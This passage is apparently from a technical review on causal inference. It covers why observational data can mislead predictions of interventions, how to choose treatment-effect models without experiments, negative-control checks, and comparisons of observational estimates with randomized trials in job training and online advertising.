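Excitation alone gave a lower controlled-flow error than coverage alone in all five runs. The energy landscape is a curve whose slope gives the drift when u = 0, with a valley at each stable state. With so few points, excitation alone had no consistent advantage for the landscape, which makes sense because the landscape does not involve the gain.

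Neither excitation nor coverage did well alone, though. A model that had the drift without input exactly right but left out the input would have a controlled-flow error of about 1.6 on this grid. Excitation alone did no better than that, probably because the training data included so few states between and beyond the valleys. Coverage alone did much worse, probably because the network could not represent the input's effect, so fitting it to calibration points with an input distorted its model of the system itself. More calibration barely helped, and the error was still 2.83 with 20 points.

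The cubic equation has five coefficients, which two or three points cannot determine, and at that stage it failed to produce two stable states in any of the 20 held-out systems. The network pretrained on driven data produced them in 18. By eight points, however, the cubic equation had the lower controlled-flow error, and with more points its error approached zero. Pretraining on driven systems was therefore useful only when measurements of the new system were very scarce. A few more measurements that included some input, combined with the right equation, worked better. (Nobody has the right equation for a brain.)

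The numbers should not be applied to real recordings. The researchers gave the networks the exact drift as their training target, whereas a real analyst would have to estimate it from noisy changes in x. There was also no measurement noise, and the state had only one dimension. The passive network was worse than the driven one even at predicting passive trajectories, so this is not an example of high observational accuracy alongside low interventional accuracy. The likelihood argument, rather than this experiment, shows that observational accuracy can fail completely to predict interventional accuracy.

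Passive recordings can still help predict the response to stimulation if other evidence links the two. García Alanis and colleagues mention earlier work in which the connectivity between brain regions at rest partly explained how strongly different regions responded to stimulation, but finding that link required stimulating brains.

### Temperature and moisture that moved together

An input can vary widely and still be uninformative if another input always varies with it. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (Kraus, 2026) gives an example from materials engineering, using a simulated plate with a hole in it. The material's stiffness, expansion and resistance to damage depend on temperature and moisture.

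Warm air tends to be dry, and in the observational data, from four tests in natural climates, temperature and moisture had a correlation of −0.998. The interventional data came from four tests in a climate chamber, where the experimenter sets the two independently. Both datasets include both variables, so there is no hidden confounder, and Kraus therefore describes the problem as a lack of overlap. To separate the effects of temperature and moisture, an analyst needs data in which temperature varies while moisture stays the same.

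The damage threshold, which is the strain at which the material starts to break down, shows what goes wrong. In the simulation, the climate multiplies this threshold by

exp(θ_T·T + θ_w·w)

where T and w are scaled departures from a reference temperature and moisture. The true values are θ_T = 0 and θ_w = −0.4, so moisture weakens the material and temperature has no effect. But if w always equals −0.8T, the exponent is 0.32T, and a model with θ_T = 0.32 and θ_w = 0 fits just as well. According to that model, heat makes the material tougher. In a hot, dry climate (T = 0.6, w = −0.48), both versions give a threshold of 1.21 times the reference value. In a hot, humid one (T = 0.8, w = 0.8), the true threshold falls to 0.73 times the reference value, while the wrong model has it rising to 1.29.

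Kraus's method made an error of this kind every time. At a realistic level of measurement noise, all ten models learned from the observational data missed the effect of moisture on the damage threshold. None of the ten learned from chamber data confused temperature with moisture. Kraus then used five models of each kind to predict the force on the plate in two new tests:

| Data behind the model | Mean error, hot and dry | Mean error, hot and humid | Largest error, hot and humid |
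|---|---|---|---|
| Natural climates | 3.6% | 16.9% | 41.5% |
| Climate chamber | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The hot, dry test resembles the natural climates in the training data. An engineer who checked the first group of models only on a test like that would probably have accepted them. Models built from observational data still had a mean error of 13.9% in the hot, humid climate when they kept all 13 candidate effects, so the method's preference for models with few effects did not cause the error.

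Because the correlation was −0.998 rather than exactly −1, the data departed slightly from the usual pattern. When Kraus removed the noise, these small departures were enough for the method to recover every effect from the observational data. But a correlation this strong multiplies the variance of the separate estimates by about 209, so realistic noise obscures the departures. More data of the same kind could still reduce the confusion here, which it never could for an input fixed at zero. Noise in the measured displacements also biases the estimates, however, and more data would not remove that bias. At three times the realistic noise level, the method failed to find the correct set of effects in every one of the five runs with either kind of data.

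Each chamber test changed either the average temperature or the average moisture from its reference value, never both. The good predictions for the hot, humid climate therefore depended on the two effects adding up in the exponent, as they did in the simulation. A model built on that assumption would miss any extra harm from heat and moisture together. Kraus also had an algorithm choose four additional tests from a library of nine by how much they would narrow the estimates. It always included the cold, dry test, which was far from the natural climates, and its choices ranked second or third among the 126 possible sets, while the one-at-a-time design ranked 62nd. The better-ranked designs did not reduce mistakes about which effects exist, because the remaining mistakes came from bias.

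A model that predicted forces accurately could still make other errors. In the hot, humid test, four of the five chamber models underestimated the average damage to the plate by 23% to 29%.

### A dosing regime that no patient had received

An intensive-care dataset can lack the particular regime a doctor is asking about, even though doses vary from hour to hour and from patient to patient. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, November 2026) tested both forecasting and the prediction of treatment responses on intensive-care records.

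ICare-DT is a digital twin, meaning a model of an individual patient that updates as new data about that patient arrive. Li and colleagues trained it on 140,473 hospital stays to forecast whether vital signs such as heart rate would cross their average value in the training data. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to one who does not (0.5 is chance). Forecasts that used the latest hours beat the model's own forecasts from hour 6 for the same time window in all 12 settings, by 0.073 to 0.153. When the researchers replaced the new hours with those of a similar patient, the forecasts became worse than the ones from hour 6. The improvement therefore came from the patient's own measurements. (A standard gradient-boosted model reading the same hours was slightly more accurate still.)

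The test of treatment responses was semi-synthetic because the true effects had to be known. It used real records from 400 patients, but replaced the drug doses with simulated ones and added a heart-rate response of known size to phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The effect varied between patients with a standard deviation of 3.5 beats per minute. Patients received doses in varying patterns between hours 6 and 53, then none until hour 90. The learners had to predict how each patient's heart rate would change over the next 12 hours if continuous dosing began at hour 90, which no patient in the data had experienced.

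None of 16 standard learners beat the baseline of predicting zero effect for every patient. The score was the standard deviation, across patients, of the error in the predicted effect. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change this score, so a learner could beat the baseline only by predicting which patients would respond more than others. Most learners' predictions had almost no correlation with the true effects (at most 0.124 in either direction).

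Two learners reached correlations of 0.20 to 0.31, but in two of the three sets of patients their predictions varied 2.4 to 2.7 times as much as the true effects. Predictions with a correlation of r beat predicting zero on this score only if their standard deviation is less than 2r times that of the true effects, or less than 0.62 times even at a correlation of 0.31. These learners had picked up a weak signal but exaggerated it so much that predicting zero would have scored better.

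The records did contain information about each patient's response. Another learner was given the form of the response, the distribution of sensitivity among patients and the way the outcomes had been recorded, but no patient's true effect. From the same records, it explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the effects. The doses before hour 54 provided some information about each patient's sensitivity, and the learner could apply it to continuous dosing because it had been given the form of the response.

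Li and colleagues could not establish that the standard learners failed because the regime was new, since the learners might have failed on a familiar regime too. They had planned to score the learners at hour 30 or 42 as well, when patients were still receiving doses. The simulated doses did not meet their criteria for overlap at either hour, so they did not run the comparison.

The 16 learners were different models from the forecaster, and nobody tested the forecaster on these effects, so the results don't show that one model can forecast well and predict effects badly. An earlier version of ICare-DT simulated treatments on an older benchmark, where its mean error for average effects was 0.021, compared with 0.017 for predicting zero. That version had a timing fault, and most of the true average effects in the benchmark were zero, so the result is weak evidence about the current model.

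A next step is to learn the form of the response from the data, and Li and colleagues built a model, ICare-RH, to do this. In a fully simulated test, its predictions had a correlation of 0.786 with the true effects. Before scoring it on the real records, they ran it on copies of those records with no drug response added. Its predicted effects should have varied at most a quarter as much on these copies as on the originals. They varied between 0.43 and 1.05 times as much, so the researchers did not go on to score it on the real records. The model may have been treating slow drift in patients' heart rates as a response to the drug.

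Drug effects were harder to recover when all patients followed the same dosing schedule. To see how much information the records held, Li and colleagues fitted regressions directly to the true effects, which is possible only in a simulation. The best regression explained 33% of the variance when dosing patterns differed between patients. When everybody received doses in the same hours, it explained 24%, but this estimate was too uncertain to establish that it exceeded the researchers' minimum of 20%. The outcome also has to be measured often enough. The recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, but the recorded level of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, changed in only 4%. Even regressions fitted to the true effects could not reliably recover a drug's effect on creatinine at any effect size the researchers tried.

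### What stimulation adds to neural models

Neuroscientists often describe brain activity with a state-space model, in which a few unobserved variables evolve over time and generate the recorded signals. These models have the additional problem that rotating the unobserved variables, and adjusting the rest of the model to match, changes which variable drives which but leaves the predicted recordings the same.

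*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) proves that stimulation data can determine the unobserved variables up to their order, scale and zero point. The proof requires that, for every pair of variables, some stimulation acts on one and not the other. It also assumes that stimulation completely overrides whatever normally drives the variable it acts on, which a real electrode may not do.

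Tolle and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with two stable states. When the training data included no stimulation, the model recovered the true dynamics hardly better than chance. Accuracy rose steadily as they added stimulation pulses, and came close to its maximum at about 600. With the number of pulses held constant, varying their strength improved recovery by 1.86 standard deviations, and making their timing irregular improved it by 0.71. Recovery was worst with pulses of one strength at regular intervals, and they say many real stimulation datasets look much like that.

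In the same simulations, rollout accuracy closely tracked how well a model recovered the true dynamics. Rollout accuracy is how well the model predicts the rest of a recording from only its starting state and the stimulations. Reconstruction accuracy, which is how well the model reproduces a recording after receiving all of it, stayed near its maximum even when the model had failed to recover the dynamics. The held-out trials in these tests included new stimulations, so rollout accuracy partly measured how well the model predicted the effects of interventions.

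In recordings from one epilepsy patient's brain, a nonlinear model's rollouts correlated at 0.71 with the responses to stimulation at a site absent from training, compared with 0.37 for a linear model's. Both models had learned from stimulation at other sites, the nearest only 3.5 mm away. The comparison therefore shows that the nonlinear model helped, but not how much the stimulation data contributed.

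A model may need very little stimulation data if the physics is well enough understood. In *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation*, Lotlikar, Tanoh and colleagues (2026) modelled cells in isolated macaque retina with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how electrical currents through a cell's membrane produce a nerve impulse. These equations already include the effect of an injected current on a cell, so the gain is no longer a free parameter that only stimulation data can determine. The team fitted each cell's model to the electrical waveform the cell produced when responding to light, and to the smallest current at each single electrode that made the cell fire half the time. They then predicted whether the cell would fire when three electrodes delivered current together.

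Across 37 cells and about 320,000 combinations of currents, the best version was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a neural network trained on three-electrode responses from other cells and 85.8% for a simple rule that the cell fires if the current at any electrode exceeds that electrode's threshold. Lotlikar and colleagues chose the best version from 64 combinations of fitting targets by its accuracy on these same cells, so 90.6% slightly overstates its accuracy. That version was fitted only to the thresholds and one feature of the waveform's size. Fitting to all the features gave 89.5%.

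Another version without the thresholds as inputs still reached 89.7%. The thresholds may have helped it indirectly, since the general test procedure rescales the current at each electrode to match them. All the tests also used pulses of the same shape and duration. The fitted models poorly reproduced the duration of the cells' own impulses, and Lotlikar and colleagues expect the properties that determine that duration to matter much more for pulses of other durations.

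## Choosing among models without an experiment

Suppose the imaginary hospital has recorded severity and everything else that guided its doctors, so that adjustment is valid, and someone must choose among several teams' models of the drug's effect. Held-out records show each model's factual error, which is its prediction error on the outcome each patient had under the treatment they received. They don't show its PEHE, because no patient's true effect is in the records. The model with the lowest factual error may not have the lowest PEHE, even if a coin flip decided every treatment.

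### A model that ignores the treatment

Let X₁, X₂ and the noise be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let T be a fair coin flip (1 for treatment, 0 for none), and let

Y = 10X₁ + T·X₂ + noise

Treatment changes a unit's outcome by X₂, so it raises the outcome for half the units and lowers it for the other half. The variance of Y is 100 + 0.5 + 1 = 101.5. A model that predicts 10X₁ has an R² of 100/101.5, or about 0.985, but it predicts no effect for any unit, so its PEHE is 1. A model that predicts T·X₂ has an R² of only about 0.005, but it predicts every effect correctly, so its PEHE is 0.

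A model with both terms would have a lower factual error than these two if it estimated both accurately, but a small error in the first term can put it behind the model that ignores the treatment. Suppose a third team includes both terms and estimates the first as 9X₁ instead of 10X₁. Its effects are all exactly right, but its mean squared error is 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the model that ignores the treatment. An error of just over 7% in the coefficient of X₁, which has nothing to do with the effect, is enough to make the third team's model rank lower.

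To see why, let the propensity e(x) be the probability that a unit with characteristics x receives the treatment, let m(x) be the average outcome of such units whatever their treatment, and let τ(x) be their CATE. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2023), in *How to select predictive models for causal inference?*, use a decomposition in which the outcome is m(x) + (T − e(x))·τ(x) plus noise. If we write a model's predictions in the same form, its mean squared error splits into three parts, each averaged over units:

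factual error = noise + (error about m)² + e(1 − e) × (error about τ)²

For the model 10X₁ this is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and for T·X₂ it is 1 + 100 + 0 = 101. Only the last part concerns the effect, and its weight e(1 − e) is at most a quarter. If the effect is a small part of the outcome's variance, as it often is, the middle part determines the ranking.

The weight also shrinks where overlap is poor. At a propensity of 0.95, the weight is 0.0475, about a fifth of its maximum, so factual error is least sensitive to mistakes about the effect where almost everybody gets the same treatment. Doutreligne and Varoquaux show this with simulated patients. The treatment helps only those in bad health, and few of them go untreated. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted deaths better than a linear model but estimated the treatment effects worse. The linear model had the wrong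 shape, but it extrapolated better to the sickest untreated patients.

Errors can also cancel when a model's predictions are subtracted to estimate an effect. A severely ill patient at the hospital has a 40% risk of death with the drug and 50% without it. One model predicts 43% and 47%, and another predicts 45% and 55%. The first is closer on both predictions but estimates the effect as −4 percentage points, while the second correctly estimates it as −10. Curth and van der Schaar (2023) give the general form of this example in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*.

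### What a low factual error guarantees

Factual error does limit how wrong the effects can be. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, imagine a "topsy-turvy" world with the same patients, in which doctors tend to prescribe the opposite of what they really prescribed. A model that predicts outcomes well in both worlds must be nearly right about the effects. Nobody has records from the second world, so they replace the error there with the error in the real one, plus a penalty for how much treated and untreated patients differ:

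PEHE² ≤ 2 × (factual error among untreated + factual error among treated + B × distance − 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome among units with the same characteristics, which no model can predict. The distance measures how much the characteristics of treated and untreated units differ, and is zero in a randomized trial. B is a constant that depends on the model and how smoothly outcomes vary. The bound assumes overlap and no hidden confounding.

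This means that if a model's factual errors are close to the noise level in both groups, and the groups are alike, its effect estimates must be close to right. But a model with lower factual error can still have worse effect estimates. For the model 10X₁ above, the bound on PEHE² is 2 × (1 + 2 − 2) = 2 and the true value is 1, while for T·X₂ the bound is 2 × (101 + 101 − 2) = 400 and the true value is 0. An analyst with real data usually can't evaluate the bound, because σ² is unknown and, as Shalit and colleagues say, B can't be computed for most of the distances they consider.

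They used the bound mainly to design a training method. Their network, CFR, learns to predict outcomes while a penalty keeps its internal representations of treated and untreated units similar. They tested it on IHDP, a benchmark that combines the real characteristics of 747 children with simulated outcomes. The penalty lowered the PEHE on new children from 0.95 to 0.76. On the children in the training and validation data, separate linear regressions for the two treatment groups estimated the average effect with less error than CFR (0.14 against 0.25), but their PEHE was more than three times as large. The best model for the average effect may therefore not be the best for individual patients.

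### Scores that stand in for the missing effect

Since the true effects are missing, an analyst can try to construct a substitute for them. With a plug-in surrogate, the analyst fits a new effect model to the held-out records, treats its predictions as the true effects, and scores each candidate by its mean squared difference from them. But choosing the surrogate raises the original problem again, and a candidate that makes the same errors as the surrogate will get too good a score. In the example above, an ordinary linear regression on X₁, X₂ and T would estimate an effect of about zero for everybody. If that regression is the surrogate, the model that ignores the treatment scores almost perfectly and the model that has every effect right scores badly.

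Pseudo-outcomes avoid fitting a final effect model. They replace each unit's unknown effect with a number computed from that unit's own outcome, which may be absurd for the unit but is right on average. The simplest kind uses inverse propensities:

treated: Y / e(x)
untreated: −Y / (1 − e(x))

A severe patient at the hospital has a treatment propensity of 0.8. A death therefore counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the patient was treated and as −1/0.2 = −5 if not, and survivors count as zero. Neither 1.25 nor −5 is a possible effect on a risk of death, but the average pseudo-outcome among severe patients is 0.8 × 0.40 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.50 × 5 = −0.10, the correct effect. The analyst scores each candidate by the mean squared difference between its predicted effects and the pseudo-outcomes. With enough data, the candidate with the smallest effect error gets the best score.

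The doubly robust version starts from predicted outcomes μ₁(x) with treatment and μ₀(x) without it, and uses the unit's own outcome only to correct them:

treated: μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (Y − μ₁(x)) / e(x)
untreated: μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) − (Y − μ₀(x)) / (1 − e(x))

The average is right if either the predicted outcomes or the propensities are right. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 30% risk of death for every severe patient, with or without the drug. With correct propensities, the corrections average (0.40 − 0.30) − (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.10, so the estimated effect is still correct.

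The R-loss works with departures from the average. It scores a candidate's predicted effect τ̂(x) by the mean of

[(Y − m(x)) − (T − e(x)) × τ̂(x)]²

Overall, 42% of severe patients die. The death rate is 2 points lower among the treated and 8 points higher among the untreated. An effect of −10 points predicts both differences, because (1 − 0.8) × (−10) = −2 and (0 − 0.8) × (−10) = +8. Of the terms in the earlier decomposition, the R-loss keeps the noise and the effect term but drops the m term that made factual error misleading. It also keeps the weight e(1 − e), so errors in the effect still count for less where overlap is poor.

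These are the scores of the two models from the start of the section, if the analyst knows e, m, μ₁ and μ₀ exactly:

| Score (lower is better) | Model 10X₁ | Model T·X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 1.5 | 101 |
| Inverse-propensity pseudo-outcomes | 406 | 405 |
| Doubly robust pseudo-outcomes | 5 | 4 |
| R-loss | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| True squared PEHE | 1 | 0 |

The right model scores better on all three pseudo-outcomes, but only barely on the inverse-propensity one, because the full variation of Y goes into it. The gap reaches two standard errors at about 6,500 held-out units with inverse propensities and about 70 with either of the others. In practice the analyst also has to estimate e, m, μ₁ and μ₀. Statisticians call these nuisance models because they are needed only to estimate something else, and errors in them carry over into the score.

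None of these scores corrects for a missing confounder. Without the severity column, all three would be lowest for a model in which the drug raises the risk of death by 15 percentage points.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The best evidence for using factual error comes from *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020), which trained neural networks to imitate three real datasets. Two compare trainees from a well-known job-training study with people from a survey (PSID in one, CPS in the other), and the third is about twins. The networks can generate each unit's outcome both with and without treatment, so the researchers knew the true effects and could score estimates against them. They ran 1,568 estimators, combining four estimation strategies with 15 kinds of machine-learning model and about ten settings of each.

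Among models of one kind, such as decision trees of different depths, those with lower factual error usually had lower error about effects. The median rank correlation between the two errors was between 0.77 and 0.92, depending on the dataset and on whether the researchers looked at average effects or PEHE. In 82% to 96% of comparisons, the model that predicted better also estimated effects at least as well. Neal and colleagues conclude that it is rational to choose a model's settings by predictive accuracy.

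But when they tuned each kind of model this way and compared the selected models, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.04 on the job-training data. On the twins it was 0.94 for the average effect and 0.41 for PEHE. Their detailed results suggest one reason for the low correlations on the job-training data. On the PSID version, six of the tuned models that took the treatment as one input among many had exactly the same error about the average effect, about $13,125, with no variation between samples. That would happen if all six had dropped the treatment and predicted no effect, as the model 10X₁ does.

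Simulators can also generate realistic data while getting the effects wrong. Neal and colleagues ran statistical tests to check that the generated data resembled the real data, but such tests can only compare records, not effects. On IHDP, where they knew the true effects, their network passed every test and put the average effect at 4.2, close to the true value of 4.0, but its error on individual effects (PEHE) was 51.5. They plausibly attribute this error to the small training sample of 374 children.

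Curth and van der Schaar compared selection rules using real patients' characteristics and simulated outcomes. They varied how complicated the effect was, whether the treatment was confounded and whether the models suited the data. Each rule used 500 held-out units to choose among ten candidates, which paired five estimation strategies with either linear regression or boosted trees. No rule was best in every setting. When the treatment was confounded and the effect was simple, the doubly robust score and the R-loss did much better than factual error. When the effect was complicated, factual error tended to do better, and they suggest that the noise added by the surrogates then outweighs their benefit.

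The researchers also examined why selecting by factual error sometimes does worse. Some effect models output only an effect, so factual error cannot score them. But even with those models removed and treatment randomized, selecting by pseudo-outcome scores still yielded better effect models than selecting by factual error did, though the models it yielded were worse at predicting outcomes. Reweighting factual error to correct for differences between the treated and untreated groups made no difference. So the main problem was that factual error measures how well a model predicts outcomes rather than how well it estimates effects.

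Curth and van der Schaar use the term "congeniality bias" for a score's tendency to rate models more highly when they resemble it. When a plug-in surrogate didn't select the best candidate, it disproportionately selected one built the same way as the surrogate. Pseudo-outcome scores showed less of this bias, and those based on linear regression even selected boosted trees more often than linear models.

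*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these comparisons of selection scores. It used 34 scores to choose among 415 effect models on 78 datasets. Three are the RealCause datasets, and the other 75 come from a 2016 data-analysis competition (ACIC) and have real characteristics and simulated outcomes. The table shows how far the squared PEHE of the chosen model exceeded that of the best candidate. A T-learner fits separate outcome models for treated and untreated units, and an S-learner fits a single model with treatment as an input.

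| Score | ACIC 2016 | Job training (CPS) | Job training (PSID) | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, T-learner | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| Plug-in, S-learner | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Doubly robust (with T-learner) | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| Inverse propensity | 321% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
| R-loss | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |

Mahajan and colleagues found that the simple plug-in does as well as the doubly robust score, although Curth and van der Schaar had found that plug-ins based on T-learners were among the worst. Mahajan and colleagues attribute their result to tuning, because they used software that automatically searches for the best nuisance models, while earlier studies had tried a few settings by hand. This fits with congeniality bias, since a surrogate that is nearly right has few errors that a candidate model could share.

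The results for the R-loss are harder to explain. Doutreligne and Varoquaux recommend the R-loss based on their simulations, and it did well in Curth and van der Schaar's. Here, though, it is the worst of the five in two of the four columns and the second worst in the other two. Doutreligne and Varoquaux also describe an earlier comparison by Schuler and colleagues, in which the R-loss clearly did best with randomized treatment but did worse than plain or reweighted factual error in half of the simulations with observational data. Poor overlap may partly explain this, since the R-loss gives little weight to units whose treatment was nearly certain, while PEHE weights all units equally. The treatment groups in Curth and van der Schaar's main simulations were of equal size, which would have hidden the problem.

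The results of RealCause conflict less with the others than they seem to, because factual error worked there for choosing the settings of one kind of model, while its failure on the job-training data was in choosing between kinds. Mahajan and colleagues similarly split the choice in two. They first chose the best model within each estimation strategy, using a score suited to that strategy, and then compared the winners. This did better in about 29% of cases and never did significantly worse. Their main comparison leaves out factual error, so it doesn't show how much worse an analyst would do by using that instead. On the ACIC data, selecting with even the best score gave models whose squared effect error was 56% above that of the best available model.

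### Newer selection methods

Recent methods try to say how sure the analyst can be of the choice. Comparing two models is easier than scoring either one, because the difference between their squared errors is

(τ̂₁ − τ)² − (τ̂₂ − τ)² = τ̂₁² − τ̂₂² − 2τ(τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)

Because the unknown τ² cancels, the analyst needs only an estimate of τ that is right on average. *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) builds on pairwise comparisons of relative error, adding sample splitting and a correction for testing many pairs at once to control the chance of a wrong selection. *Structure-Adaptive Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Kernel Methods* (2026) divides the data into three parts, one to train the candidates, one to fit the nuisance models and one to choose among the candidates. This prevents a candidate from gaining an advantage by sharing training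 data with the score.

Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, questions whether researchers should choose models by PEHE at all. Companies usually want to know whom to treat first, and they judge a model by measures such as the difference in outcome between treated and untreated people among the 20% with the highest predicted benefit. Panagopoulos compared 19 methods on 112 datasets with simulated outcomes and five real datasets. On the simulated datasets, the method with the best PEHE on average ranked about 10th to 13th on three of these targeting measures and about 5th on factual error.

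This is weaker evidence against PEHE than it looks. The targeting measures use the raw difference between treated and untreated units, which is fair only if treatment was randomized. Most of the simulated datasets are versions of IHDP, whose creators deliberately removed a biased subset of the treated children. A method that correctly adjusts for this bias may therefore score badly, because the targeting measures don't adjust for it. The finding that rankings on simulated outcomes didn't hold for real ones is more worrying for the benchmarks above. In a comparison of six methods on about 14 million advertising records, the method that did best with simulated outcomes was competitive but not the best with real ones, even though the people and treatments were the same.

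### Outcomes the treatment cannot have affected

All the scores in this section assume that the records contain every confounder. An analyst can't confirm this from the records, but can look for evidence against it without running an experiment. The usual tool is a negative-control outcome, which the treatment cannot have affected but which is probably affected by the same confounders. The analyst repeats the analysis with this outcome in place of the real one, and any effect that appears is spurious.

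Suppose that 30% of the hospital's severe patients and 10% of its mild ones were in intensive care in the month before their doctors decided whether to prescribe the drug, and that the stay itself did not influence the decision. If the severity column is missing, 26% of treated patients and 14% of untreated ones had such a stay, so the drug appears to have raised the rate of intensive care stays by 12 points, even though the stays came first. Including severity in the model removes the difference. The 12-point difference is a sign that the model without severity is flawed, but it does not give the size of the error in the drug's estimated effect on deaths, which the same missing column distorts by 22.5 points.

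If the check fails because doctors prescribed the drug in response to the stay in intensive care, the stay is itself a confounder and belongs among the model's inputs. It can then no longer serve as a check, because the model will predict it perfectly from itself.

Passing a negative-control check proves much less than failing one. If the analyst had used broken arms in childhood, which are probably no more common in severe patients than in mild ones, the check would have found nothing even with severity missing. A negative control only detects confounders that affect it, and the one that matters may be something that doesn't, such as a doctor's hunch about a patient's prognosis. The biases from two hidden causes can also cancel out for the control but not for the real outcome. A small sample can also hide bias. With 500 patients in each group and a control that occurs in 20% of them, the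 95% interval around a difference of zero runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points, which is wide enough to include a bias as large as many real drug effects.

Negative controls are also a poor way to rank models, because a method that ignores the treatment would get a perfect score. The same is true of Jung and colleagues' test on outcomes from before treatment.

The analyst can also swap the treatment instead of the outcome, and use one that cannot have worked, such as a prescription that the patient never collected. If patients with uncollected prescriptions die more often than patients without any prescription, the doctors probably knew something that the records lack. (Or people who don't collect their medicines are different in some other way.)

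An easier version is to shuffle the treatment column at random, refit the model and confirm that the effect vanishes. This can catch programming errors and overfitting, but it can't catch confounding, because shuffling breaks the link between treatment and every other variable, including severity. The hospital's treatment-only model would pass this test even though it has the sign of the drug's effect wrong.

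## Comparing observational estimates with randomized trials

Negative controls can expose a bad estimate, but researchers need an experiment to learn what the right estimate would have been. A within-study comparison uses a randomized trial that has already been run. Researchers keep the trial's treated group, replace its control group with untreated people from ordinary records, and estimate the effect from these two groups. They then compare this estimate with the trial's result.

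Both calculations use the same treated people, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from a wrong prediction of what would have happened to them without treatment. Such comparisons therefore usually concern the average effect among people who received the treatment (the "average effect on the treated") rather than among everybody.

### Job training and borrowed controls

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) revisits the best-known example, which the economist Robert LaLonde published in 1986. LaLonde used a trial of the National Supported Work program, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. According to the trial, the program raised average earnings in 1978 by $886 for men and $851 for women.

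LaLonde replaced the 425 men in the control group with men from two national surveys, the CPS (15,922 men) and the PSID (2,490 men). In 1975, before the training, men in the trial had earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group. LaLonde also tried smaller subsets of the survey groups that were more similar to the trainees. He ran seven regression models, which adjusted for various combinations of age, education, race and earlier earnings. With the trial's own controls, all seven estimates were similar. With survey controls, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, which would mean that training had greatly reduced earnings.

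LaLonde's goodness-of-fit tests were little help in identifying which models came close to the trial's result. Heckman and Hotz replied in 1989 that specification tests could at least rule out the worst models, but this still left many models that fitted reasonably well and rested on different assumptions.

Ten years later, Dehejia and Wahba recovered LaLonde's data on men and reached the opposite conclusion. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 62% of the original trainees and a trial estimate of $1,794. They then estimated each man's probability of being a trainee and compared trainees only with survey men who had similar probabilities. Their estimates came close to the trial's, which they attributed to discarding the survey men who were unlike any trainee. But when Smith and Todd applied the newer methods to LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks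 1974 earnings, the estimates did not match the trial's.

Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with a range of modern methods. The raw difference between Dehejia and Wahba's trainees and the CPS men is −$8,497. After adjustment, every method gave a positive effect, and several came close to $1,794. Imbens and Xu then trimmed the data, which means they removed people with no close counterpart in the other group. The estimates moved closer together and centered on the trial's answer for the remaining trainees, $1,911. (Trimming costs less precision than one might expect. Comparing 185 trainees with 185 matched men instead of all 15,922 raises the standard error by only about 40%, if earnings vary equally in both groups.)

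With the PSID men, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. After trimming, they were closer to one another but all negative, while the trial's estimate for the same trainees was +$306. The samples were too small for that gap to be statistically significant. Once overlap was good, most methods also agreed with each other on LaLonde's original sample of men, but disagreed with the trial. The methods can agree and still be wrong because none of them corrects for a missing confounder.

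Training that started after 1975 can't have changed earnings in 1975, so estimating its effect on them serves as a placebo check, or negative control. Every method with survey controls failed this check, estimating a large negative effect. This happened even with the CPS men, for whom the estimated effect on 1978 earnings was about right, so an analyst without the trial would have had good reason to distrust that estimate. The check is stricter than the main analysis, though, because it can't adjust for 1975 earnings, which may be an important confounder. Imbens and Xu contrast it with a study of Massachusetts lottery players, where six years of earlier earnings were available and the placebo checks found no such effect.

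### Whether better prediction reduced the bias

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used more than 5,000 user characteristics, where LaLonde had a handful, and covered 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Each experiment withheld an ad from a random control group. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. Whether a user saw it depended on how often they visited Facebook and on an auction that favored users who seemed likely to respond. To get observational estimates, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared exposed with unexposed users in the test group, as an advertiser who had not run an experiment would have to do.

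The data included age, activity on Facebook, interests, earlier purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond to the ad. Deep neural networks predicted who would see the ad, with a median AUROC of 0.76, and who would take the action the advertiser wanted, with a median of 0.79. One method matched users with similar predicted chances of seeing the ad, and the other combined both predictions in a doubly robust estimate.

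The results are in terms of lift, the extra actions due to the ad as a percentage of those the exposed users would have taken anyway. Marketers divide actions into stages of a "purchase funnel", from looking at a page to buying something. These are the median lifts:

| Stage of the funnel | Experiment | Doubly robust | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (such as viewing a page) | 29% | 83% | 173% |
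| Middle (such as adding to a cart) | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Lower (such as buying) | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A moderate prediction error can produce errors of this size in the estimated effect. Suppose 100,000 people see an ad and 1,050 of them buy the product, when 1,000 would have bought it anyway. The ad caused 50 extra sales, a lift of 5%. If a model predicts that 847 would have bought it anyway, that prediction is only 15% too low, but the estimated effect is 203 extra sales, a lift of 24%.

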